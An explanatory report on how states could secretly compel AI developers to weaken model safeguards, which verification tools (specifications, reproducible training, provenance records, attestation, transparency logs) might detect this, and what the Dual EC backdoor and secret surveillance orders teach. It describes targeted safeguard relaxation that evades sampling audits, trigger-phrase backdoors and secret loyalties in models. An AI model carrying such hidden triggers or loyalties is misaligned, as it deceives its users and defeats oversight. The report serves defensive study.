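# Protecting AI safety properties from state coercion with open specifications and verifiable builds

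## What would a secret, state-ordered change to an AI model be, and what would it take to notice one?

Most people who use a large AI model never hold a copy of it. They send questions to servers that the model's developer owns or rents, and get text back. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build their models to have safety properties, which are things a model should always or never do, such as refusing to help build a weapon. They uphold those properties with safeguards: training, standing instructions, filters, monitoring and contract terms. A government that wanted to weaken a safeguard might break into the servers. It might also order the developer to weaken it and attach a gag order, a legal duty not to reveal the order's existence or contents. A compelled change is a change to a product that a state obtains by legal order or by threat.

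Governments already shape AI products in the open. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12 the US government, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, put export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to keep out foreign nationals but could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had worked with officials on a stricter filter. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in the same weeks OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers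 the Trump administration had approved, at the administration's request.

The news covered all this, and the safeguard got stricter. A secret order to loosen a safeguard would be harder to notice.

### What determines a model's behaviour

A model starts with its developer's intentions for how it should behave, which some developers write down in a behavioural specification. The specification affects the model only by guiding the people who run the training pipeline, which is the data, code, settings and machines that produce the model. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe the usual stages: a long first training on a very large dataset, then fine-tuning on a smaller one, then further tuning on examples that people have ranked from better to worse. They assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects, covering the steps from data collection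 to the model's final answer, and found that it drew in 11,508 further software packages and about 392 million lines of code.

The pipeline produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. An engineer can read a training script and work out what it does, but nobody can do that with weights, which is why Cesarano and Monperrus treat them as a different sort of object from ordinary software. Reading a file of weights would not show whether a safeguard had been trained in or out, because the file is a long list of numbers either way.

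Developers then add other components around the weights. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Most developers keep these confidential, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of system prompts, though some have begun to publish some of them. Another is the filter, often a smaller AI system that monitors the exchange and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Filters can matter a great deal. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release but gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, yet it says the two "share the same underlying model" and differ in their safeguards. If that means identical weights, comparing the weights alone would not distinguish the public product from the one the company considered too risky to release publicly.

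The last part of the system is the servers and the settings that route each customer's requests. These settings can send different customers to different versions of a model without anyone changing the model itself. Such routing has innocent uses. For example, when Fable 5's filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose, even if the model's weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that current AI rules mostly apply to the weights, while many changes happen in the layers around them.

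### The state as adversary

The adversary is a state with legal power over the developer. It can order the developer to change a model and forbid it to disclose the order. The state may want a change for every user or a targeted change, which reaches only chosen users while everyone else gets the normal version.

Governments could also secretly order changes to software updates, and security researchers worried about this long before chatbots. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) warned that governments "might coerce or bribe vendors" into sending compromised updates to particular users. A year later, the FBI demanded that Apple write a special version of its iPhone software to help unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple was able to disclose the order the same day, which a Princeton CITP blog post from the time, *Apple,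 FBI, and Software Transparency*, calls a rare exception to the government's usual secrecy. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, notes that many surveillance demands forbid companies to reveal them, and that there is little public documentation of governments using software updates in this way. Such cases may be rare, or gag orders may be keeping them secret.

A state-ordered change differs from both theft of the model's weights and hacking. Theft breaches secrecy but leaves the product that users get unchanged. Hacking changes the product without the developer's knowledge. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) studies that danger and recommends, among other things, that several people approve each new deployment and that logs record who approved it. These controls assume that the developer is trying to keep the intruder out. They would not stop a state-ordered change, because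 the authorised people would approve it through the normal process, on legal advice. Under the paper's proposals, the US government would also organise much of the defence, which is a weakness when a government is the one ordering the change.

The last thing a state-ordered change could be confused with is the developer's own misconduct. A company might quietly serve a cheaper model than the one it bills for, or build in a secret loyalty, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as an undisclosed tendency to advance some particular actor's interests. A compelled change and a dishonest one may look identical from outside, but the companies' incentives beforehand are different. A company that intends to cheat has every reason to avoid outside checks. Most of the hope in this field rests on companies that only fear a future order, because they have a reason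 to install those checks now, while they are still free to.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has published a specification under which its model refuses a certain kind of request, and has a safeguard to enforce this. A government orders the developer to relax the safeguard for a small group of accounts and forbids it to tell anyone. All other customers still get the normal version, and the published specification does not change. If the accounts belong to the government's own staff, nobody in the group has a motive to complain. If they belong to people the government is watching, those people have no way of knowing what everyone else gets.

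### Hashes and digital signatures

Nearly every proposed check relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A standard program reads the whole file and computes a string of fixed length. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice construct two files that share a fingerprint. So two people on different continents can check whether they hold the same 500-gigabyte file by reading each other a line of text.

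A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. The signer applies the secret key to the file's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches both the file and the key. Model publishers already sign their models this way. NVIDIA describes a signed model as a list of all its files and their hashes, with one signature covering the whole bundle. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that helped write the model-signing standard, has integrated it into the download sites run by NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a tool that also records each signing in a public log, so that a rogue employee cannot release a model in the company's name without leaving a trace.

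A valid signature shows that somebody used the secret key on this exact file. It is not evidence that the file is harmless or that the signer acted freely. Princeton CITP pointed out that even if Apple's key sits in hardware that nobody can copy, a government can demand that Apple itself use the key. A more basic limit for AI is that hashes and signatures help people who have the file, while the user of a hosted model has only the text of its replies.

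### Four questions

To notice a compelled change, an outsider would need answers to four questions. Each has a tool that its proponents hope will answer it.

| Question | Tool |
|---|---|
| **Promise.** What does the developer promise? | A published behavioural specification |
| **Training.** Did training follow the promise? | Reproducible training, by analogy with a reproducible build, in which anyone can turn the same source into a bit-for-bit identical program; failing that, a mathematical proof of the procedure |
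| **Origin.** Are these weights the product of that training? | A provenance record: a signed statement of which inputs and steps produced a file |
| **Serving.** Is this user being served those weights? | Attestation, a statement signed by hardware of what software a machine is running; and a transparency log, a public list whose entries nobody can remove or alter unnoticed |

The promise has to come first because without it there is nothing to deviate from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on openness, including whether they disclose which behaviours they permit, restrict and prohibit, and whether their policy differs between regions. The text also must not change unannounced. *Silent Revision* (2026) proposes measuring the share of material changes that developers leave out of their own accounts of revisions to a related kind of document, the frameworks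 that set out how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the case of the relaxed safeguard, the specification would be accurate for almost everybody but false for a few accounts, and nothing in the text would reveal this.

The tools for checking training are the weakest. In ordinary software, an outsider can rebuild a program from its source and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two training runs with the same data and code give different weights, because tiny differences in scheduling and rounding on the chips compound over millions of steps, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Cryptographers have begun to build proofs that a developer followed a stated procedure, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this "substantially harder" than proving that a model produced a given answer. Even if testing shows that a finished model helps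 with something dangerous, the tester cannot tell whether someone trained the safeguards away or whether they never worked well, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

A model's origin is easier to verify, at least in principle. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform that takes in a model, a dataset and settings, runs the training itself, and issues a signed record containing hashes of the inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the files can check them against the record. But the prototype signs every record with a single key that the platform manages, so readers have to trust the platform's operator, and a state with power over the operator could control what goes into the record.

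The relaxed safeguard would take effect when the model is served to users. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine give their models dated or numbered identifiers and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served today is the one the company tested.

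An outsider can still send prompts and study the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for catching providers that swap in a different model, assumes that a dishonest provider does so at random, with probability ρ for each request, and notes that swaps are hard to detect when ρ is small. Sending more prompts helps. The chance that at least one of N replies comes from the substitute model is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, which is about 95% when ρ is 1% and N is 300, although the auditor must still recognise the reply as different. A change targeted at chosen accounts breaks the assumption of randomness. For an auditor whose account is not among them, ρ is zero, so sending more prompts does not help.

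Attestation approaches the problem from the server's side. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested it with a small open model on an NVIDIA chip that has the necessary security features, and total throughput under many simultaneous requests fell by less than 3%. Performance is therefore not the main obstacle. But users have to trust the company that makes the chip instead of the company that runs the model. The question in the table is also too narrow, since a developer could serve exactly the right weights behind a different filter. A useful attestation would also have to cover the prompt, the filters and the routing.

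### Preventing, detecting and refusing

None of these tools can stop a developer from obeying an order, because a company that writes the software and runs the servers can nearly always make the change. A more modest goal than prevention is detection, which means that someone outside the company finds out about the change, preferably soon.

The prospect of detection can also help before any change is made, by giving the developer a reason to refuse. Syta and colleagues proposed that devices accept a software update only if many independent witnesses have countersigned it. They didn't expect witnesses to recognise a bad update on sight, but argued that a signing key is much less valuable to someone who needs secrecy if every use of it becomes public. In an example from Princeton CITP, a government makes Apple sign a doctored copy of iOS 11.2.1. The witnesses may not be able to find the backdoor,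 but they can see that two different files carry the same version number. A developer under such a scheme could truthfully tell officials that it cannot comply secretly.

This helps much less if the change goes to everyone, because there are then no differences between versions to notice. The US National Security Agency apparently put a backdoor of this kind in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number standard that anybody could read. Exposure also does not deter a government that does not mind it. The FBI seems to have wanted a public fight with Apple in 2016, and the export controls of June 2026 were public almost at once, but Anthropic still switched its models off.

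## What did Dual_EC_DRBG show about hiding a backdoor in an open standard?

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that stretches a little true randomness from physical sources into a long stream of numbers. Encryption software uses these numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The generator has an internal state, a number it updates as it runs, and anyone who learns the state can compute all the output that follows. The state has to stay secret even though the procedure is public and some of its output crosses the internet unencrypted.

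The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four generators in its SP 800-90 standard. NIST writes its standards for the federal government, but companies in many countries also follow them, according to Kostyuk and Landau's study of how the affair affected the agency.

### An unnamed designer

The National Security Agency (NSA), which eavesdrops on electronic communications for the US government, supplied Dual EC, but readers of the standard had little way of knowing this. NIST listed two of its staff, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, as the authors, and *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) found no document published at the time that pointed to the NSA as the source. In an internal draft, Kelsey had asked "one of the NSA guys" to check the mathematics because it was beyond his competence.

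In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where one of its constants, a point on a curve called Q, came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that the designers could have generated Q in an open, standard way, but the NSA had vetoed that and he "was not allowed to publicly discuss it". The emails became public only in 2014, when Kelsey wrote that he had not seen in 2004 why this mattered.

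Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, did see the possible backdoor and described it in a patent application in January 2005. The application became public in July 2006, but Certicom did nothing to draw attention to it. Kelsey also recalls that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem in 2005 with the American committee drafting a parallel standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

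NIST added an appendix on how to generate new points but recommended against doing so. It also required the original points for FIPS 140-2 certification, the government's approval for cryptographic products. In its history of the standard, NIST lists the option of alternative points as an early mitigation of the weakness. It was a poor one, because a vendor who took this safer option could not get Dual EC certified.

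The US also pressed for Dual EC abroad. When the international standards body ISO circulated a draft standard on random numbers in 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. The US delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC. ISO included Dual EC in the standard it published two years later.

The first public criticism of Dual EC concerned a different flaw, a slight bias in its output. The Norwegian researcher Kristian Gjøsteen showed the bias in March 2006, and two cryptographers based in the Netherlands strengthened the result in May. The obvious repair was to release far fewer bits at each step, but NIST published the standard without it. Bernstein and colleagues note that this repair would also have closed the backdoor, which nobody had yet announced publicly.

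### Two points and a secret number

In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow gave a short, informal talk at Crypto, an annual cryptography conference. Their argument used elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points that satisfy a certain equation, together with a rule for adding points. Adding a point P to itself n times gives a new point, written nP. Computing nP from n and P is easy, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to recover n from P and nP.

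Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q. If s is the secret number at some step, then, leaving out some details:

- the output comes from sQ
- the next state comes from sP.

On the curves in the standard, there is always some number e for which P = eQ. An observer can reconstruct sQ from the output by trying all values of the few missing bits. Only an observer who knows e can then compute e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which gives the next state and therefore all later output.

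Whoever chooses the points can easily know e, by picking one point and multiplying it by a secret number to get the other. Someone who only receives the finished points cannot work out e or tell whether anyone else has it. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tested the idea by replacing Q with a point for which they knew e. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of putting in a backdoor on purpose. They did not know how Q was chosen, so they did not know whether the designer had e.

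That November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor", and he advised against using Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and that it was not withdrawing the algorithm. The critics could not supply that evidence, because only someone who held e could demonstrate that anyone had it.

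### The leak, the contract and the withdrawal

Dual EC was available in dozens of commercial software libraries on NIST's list of validated products, although most academic cryptographers then thought it had been abandoned. It was even the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used toolkit from RSA Security.

On September 5, 2013, three news organisations published stories based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Revealed*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, described Bullrun, the NSA's programme for defeating encryption. According to a leaked budget document, the agency was spending more than $250 million a year on a related project to influence the design of commercial products and make them "exploitable". The project also aimed to influence standards. The reporters wrote that NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft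 cryptographers found in 2007. They did not name Dual EC, though the description fitted nothing else, and the New York Times named it a few days later. NIST reopened the standard for comment on September 10 and recommended that people stop using the algorithm.

In December, Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, citing two sources familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled RSA by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security.

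RSA (2013) "categorically" denied making a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew was flawed, or any contract meant to weaken its products. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in the field, and had relied on NIST's judgement when doubts arose in 2007. RSA did not address the $10 million in the statement. Princeton CITP thought RSA probably had not known of the flaw when it signed, but found its account of the later years weak. Deference to NIST could explain why RSA kept Dual EC as an option, but not why RSA kept it as the default, because NIST had never recommended any default.

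NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from its draft standard that April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and made the removal formal in 2015.

The case against the NSA is strong but circumstantial. It rests on memos that reporters read, the veto on an open choice of Q, the certification rule and the reported payment. Nobody outside the agency has produced e. Richard George, a senior NSA official until 2011, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had told the standard's editors to let everyone else choose their own parameters. Bernstein and colleagues know of no NSA comment on the rule that kept certified products from using their own parameters.

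Publishing the standard helped. Outsiders publicly identified the possible backdoor 14 months after NIST issued the standard, and anyone who followed the research could then avoid it. Customers who relied on certificates and default settings were not protected. NIST acted only after classified documents leaked, more than six years after this warning. The algorithm was then easy to drop, and Kostyuk and Landau find that NIST regained cryptographers' trust fairly quickly.

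The NSA seems to have worked through its reputation, its seats on committees and a commercial contract. There is no public sign that it used a legal order or a gag order. If RSA's account is true, the company did not know what it was shipping, so it had no secret to reveal and no order to refuse. A scheme that relies on a developer resisting pressure would not have helped here.

### What happened in real products

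A backdoor in a standard is useful only if products expose enough output for someone to exploit it. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) examined four software libraries that use Dual EC for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The researchers did not have the real secret value e, so they replaced the points in each library with their own, for which they knew e, and measured how long it took to break a connection on a cluster of 16 processors.

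| Library | Dual EC on by default? | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | 0.04 minutes |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 63 to 183 minutes, depending on the traffic observed |
| OpenSSL, with a bug repaired | No | From 0.02 minutes to over 83, depending on what the attacker already knows |

The large differences came from engineering choices that looked harmless, such as whether a library saved unused random bytes for later. OpenSSL is listed in a repaired form because its certified version did not run with Dual EC switched on. The certification process missed this, which suggests that the testers did not look closely.

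The number of people exposed is hard to estimate. In an internet-wide scan, 21.8 million servers responded in enough detail to examine, and 720 showed a pattern characteristic of BSAFE for Java. The C version of BSAFE, which was by far the easiest to break, leaves no such pattern by default, so the true number of BSAFE servers could be much higher.

The only known case of tampering with Dual EC in a shipped product involves Juniper Networks, whose NetScreen devices encrypted traffic between an organisation's offices and staff. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, using its own Q instead of NIST's. After the Snowden stories, Juniper told customers they were safe because it used its own Q and because a second generator processed Dual EC's output before anything used it.

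Both assurances were wrong by then. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an independent analysis of dozens of ScreenOS versions, a programming error stopped the second generator from running in the default configuration. The laboratory that certified the product did not notice. In 2012 an unknown party got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. Juniper's official releases carried the intruder's Q for about three years, until the company found unauthorised code in an internal review and announced it in December 2015. Anyone who chose the new point so as to know its secret number could have decrypted customers' traffic.

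The intruder needed to change very little, because Juniper had already built everything else the backdoor required. The new output looked as random as the old, so testing by Juniper or its customers would not have exposed the change. Juniper first restored its earlier Q, whose origin it has never explained. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' results.

A reproducible build would not have helped either. The intruder changed the source code, so an outsider who rebuilt ScreenOS from that source would have got a matching binary that contained the intruder's constant. To catch the change, someone had to look at the constant and ask why it was different.

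### Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers

Cryptographers' standard alternative to an unexplained constant is a nothing-up-my-sleeve number, which the designer derives by a simple public rule, such as taking digits of pi or hashing a published phrase, so that anyone can repeat the derivation. The name refers to magicians showing that their sleeves are empty.

Deriving Q from the hash of a published phrase would have worked well for Dual EC, because the designers could not then have known e without solving the problem whose difficulty makes elliptic curves secure. Certicom's 2005 patent application described much the same remedy, and Bernstein and colleagues identify it as the idea that Johnson was not allowed to discuss. Shumow and Ferguson went further and suggested generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

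But the method has limits. The designer still chooses the rule, and many rules look innocent, such as using pi or the square root of two, or one hash function or another. If one constant in a million has a weakness that only the designer knows about, the designer can try a million rules and publish the one that gives a weak constant. This would not have produced the Dual EC backdoor, because trying more rules does not reveal e. An honest constant also doesn't fix other flaws in the design, such as the bias in Dual EC's output, which would have been there with any Q.

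Somebody also has to check the constant in the product against the published rule. If Juniper had published a derivation for its Q, anyone who extracted the constant from ScreenOS after 2012 could have seen that it no longer matched the derivation.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI model with published weights is a little like Dual EC. Everyone can read the weights, but nobody can tell from reading them whether the developer knows something about them that users don't, such as a phrase that switches off a safeguard. Theoretical work on machine learning suggests that some such backdoors could be as hard to find as the one in Dual EC. Most buyers of AI will also rely on certificates and defaults, as RSA's customers did.

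Dual EC is mathematically very different from a large model. Shumow and Ferguson could write out all of it in three short equations, point to Q as the one constant that nobody had explained, state exactly what someone who knew its secret could do, and say how to fix it. A large model has billions of weights, all unexplained in the sense that Q was, and no known analysis isolates the few that matter or proves that the rest are harmless.

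A developer can't derive a model's weights from pi, because useful weights have to come from training. A public rule could fix the random choices in training, such as the starting values and the order of the data, but those are a small part of what shapes a model. The nearest equivalent to explaining where Q came from would be to explain the training in enough detail for others to repeat it.

A weakened AI safeguard is in one respect easier to detect than the Dual EC backdoor. Dual EC's output looked normal to everyone without the secret, whereas anyone who makes a dangerous request can see that a model has stopped refusing them. That advantage disappears if the change takes effect only after a secret phrase or only for chosen accounts.

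## Can governments lawfully order a company to change its product in secret?

The NSA seems to have got Dual EC into products through influence and a contract, both of which a company can refuse. A legal order is harder to resist, because refusing it can lead to fines and disclosing it can lead to prison.

British law already lets ministers secretly order a company to change a product, and Australian law allows this within limits. Canada's Parliament has nearly finished passing a bill that would create a similar power. American law is unsettled because the government dropped the two cases that might have settled it. Almost every publicly known order concerned access to people's data. No public case involves a secret order about how an AI model behaves, so the record shows what governments can do to technology companies in general.

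| Power | What it can require | Who approves it | What the company may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: All Writs Act | Help with carrying out another court order, such as a search warrant | A federal judge | Everything, unless the judge seals the case |
| US: national security letter | Customer records, but no change to a product | A senior FBI official, with no judge | Often only a rough count of letters |
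| UK: technical capability notice | The ability to assist with surveillance, including by removing the company's own encryption | The Home Secretary and a judicial commissioner | Nothing without the minister's permission |
| Australia: technical capability notice | A new ability to assist an agency | The Attorney-General and the communications minister | Little beyond total numbers |
| Canada: ministerial order (not yet law) | A specific technical capability | The public safety minister and the Intelligence Commissioner | Not the order itself |

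### An old American law and a locked phone

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act that required a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order would burden it and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

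Nearly forty years later, the FBI tried to use the same law to make a company write software. In December 2015, a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and investigators recovered a locked iPhone that one of the shooters had used for work. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. On February 16, 2016, Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge who had heard only from the government, ordered Apple to supply software that would switch off the erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter passcodes. The order required that the software run only on this phone.

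Apple objected publicly at once, and nine days later it asked Pym to cancel the order. It argued that Congress had considered giving courts this power and had chosen not to. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires telephone companies to make their systems capable of wiretaps, but Congress left out other kinds of service. Apple also estimated that the work would take six to ten people between two and four weeks, and it expected other prosecutors to ask for the same thing once the software existed.

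Apple's most unusual argument relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and also limits the government's power to compel it. American courts have treated computer code as speech. Apple argued that an order to write and sign code it thought dangerous would force it to express a view it rejected. The Justice Department answered that the code was functional and carried no message to the public, who would never see it.

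Pym never had to choose between them, because prosecutors asked for a delay the day before the hearing and announced a week later that they had opened the phone with outside help.

Another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in New York, reached the opposite conclusion. Prosecutors in a drug case wanted Apple to get data from an older iPhone, which Apple could do with tools it already had. Orenstein asked for Apple's opinion before deciding, which made the request public. Prosecutors told him that Apple had complied with similar orders at least 70 times since 2008. On February 29, 2016, he refused the request, ruling that the government could not use the All Writs Act to obtain a power that Congress had declined to grant. The government asked a more senior judge to review the ruling, but withdrew in April because somebody had given it the passcode.

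Magistrate judges' rulings do not bind other courts, and no higher court ruled on the question, so the two conflicting decisions left it unsettled. A president could also try to use a different law against an AI developer, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

### Lavabit, Yahoo and gag orders

Unlike Apple, Ladar Levison could not argue his case in public. He ran Lavabit, an email service with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. In the summer of 2013, the FBI obtained a court order to record information about one account. Levison offered to write his own code to collect it, but the government did not accept his terms. Prosecutors then got a warrant for the private encryption keys that protected every user's connection to Lavabit, and the court forbade Levison to discuss it.

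Ladar Levison, the owner of the email service Lavabit, first supplied its encryption keys as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, and in August 2013 he handed one over and closed the company. He said in a public notice that he could not legally describe the previous six weeks. Judges unsealed much of the case file that October.

An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 because Levison had not properly raised his main objections in the lower court, so it never decided whether the government may demand a key that exposes every user in order to watch one. Handing over a key also differs from changing a product. Lavabit's software would have kept running as before, and users checking it for alterations would have found none.

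An alleged case at Yahoo looks more like a secret compelled change. In October 2016 Joseph Menn, the reporter who had broken the story of RSA's contract, wrote for Reuters that Yahoo had built a program the year before to search all its users' incoming email for information US intelligence officials wanted. His sources said that Yahoo was obeying a classified demand, and that its own security team found the program within weeks and thought hackers had installed it. If the sources were right, Yahoo's executives had kept the change from the security team. Yahoo called the story misleading and said that no such scanning existed on its systems.

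American gag orders are better documented for national security letters, which the FBI can use to demand customer records without a judge's approval. The FBI can forbid the recipient to talk about a letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure may cause certain harms, such as endangering national security or interfering with an investigation. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not describe everything the FBI had demanded until 2015. Under reforms Congress passed that year, a recipient can make the government defend the gag in court, and the FBI has to review old gags at set points. Companies can publish the number of letters they receive, but only in broad bands such as 0 to 499. Some also publish regular statements, known as warrant canaries, that they have received no secret orders, and hope that readers will notice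 if one disappears.

National security letters cannot make anyone change a product, but American courts have allowed the gag orders that come with these letters to have no fixed end date, provided that a judge can review the orders.

### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain has a law written for this purpose. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a communications company, even one outside the UK, a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep the technical ability to assist with surveillance. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, according to *Useful Definitions*, a glossary from IPCO, the body that oversees British surveillance.

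Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice requires a company to be ready to carry out later warrants, but does not itself authorise anyone to read anything. Being ready can include being able to remove encryption that the company applied. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance cases. Throughout, section 255(8) of the Act forbids it to reveal that the notice exists.

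In its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, the campaign group Privacy International warned that a notice could require a company to send out "false security updates". Nobody has publicly documented such a notice. Parliament strengthened the system in 2024, and a government paper published by UK Parliament said the changes would help ministers prepare for multinational companies introducing technology that blocks lawful access. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) now also covers notification notices, which require a company to tell the government in advance about certain product changes.

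The Apple case became public on February 7, 2025, when the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given the company a notice in January. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a warrant. The newspaper reported that the government wanted access to users' data worldwide. Court papers described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* suggest that the notice also covered other iCloud data and required Apple to remove encryption where this was "reasonably practicable".

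On February 24 Apple began withdrawing Advanced Data Protection in the UK. It did not say why, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the law would have forbidden Apple to name a notice as the cause. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple effectively complied by removing the feature for British users. But Apple kept the feature everywhere else, so it did not give Britain the worldwide access that the Washington Post had described.

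Apple also went to the tribunal. The Home Secretary asked the judges to keep even the existence of the case secret, and later asked them not to list the hearing. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, replied that a hearing entirely in secret would be "a truly extraordinary step". In April 2025 the judges named the parties and the subject of the dispute, but deliberately did not confirm that any notice existed.

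American politicians objected to the reported order because it could have exposed US citizens' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported on October 1 that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, limited to British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that outsiders don't know whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. Days after the Financial Times report, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of an unexplained "change in circumstances".

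When someone made a freedom of information request about the notice, the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that it held anything relevant. The information regulator, the ICO, upheld that response in February 2026 (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Apple brought a second claim in July. The public learned of it in August because the tribunal had notified Privacy International and the civil liberties group Liberty (2026), which were pursuing their own case.

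### What the tribunal decided in November 2026

By then the main dispute was whether the government could keep refusing to confirm the notice. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) heard it in September in three parts: one in public, one without the campaign groups, and one that also excluded Apple. The Home Secretary argued that official confirmation would itself damage national security.

On November 19 the judges rejected this and confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri say it was the first time a court had confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

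British judges normally defer to ministers on national security, so the tribunal's reasoning matters. The government gave evidence that officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, and that leak inquiries, of which it gave no details, had found no government source for the newspaper stories. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that the press briefings had taken place and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised them. The government had also let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President, though not Congress. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) adds that the Home Secretary produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused harm.

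This gives little help to a company whose notice has never leaked. The judges relied on the fact that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about Apple's notice. If nobody had talked to the press, the government could have made a much stronger argument for secrecy, and the legal duty not to disclose would still have applied.

The notice's contents are still secret, and the judges did not decide whether it is lawful. The tribunal expects to consider that question in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, two of which the tribunal can decide wholly in public. One is whether the power covers interception outside the UK. The other is whether ministers can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers, and the answer could affect far more than iCloud. Martin notes that the government could still withdraw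 or settle, in which case the public might get no ruling on either.

### Australia's limit on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. The Act lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help or order it to give help it can already provide. The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's agreement, can also issue a technical capability notice requiring the company to build something new. The help that agencies can seek includes removing electronic protection, installing software and concealing covert actions.

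No judge has to approve a capability notice, although a company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. Anyone who discloses a notice without permission risks up to five years in prison, but companies can publish the number of notices they received over a period of at least six months.

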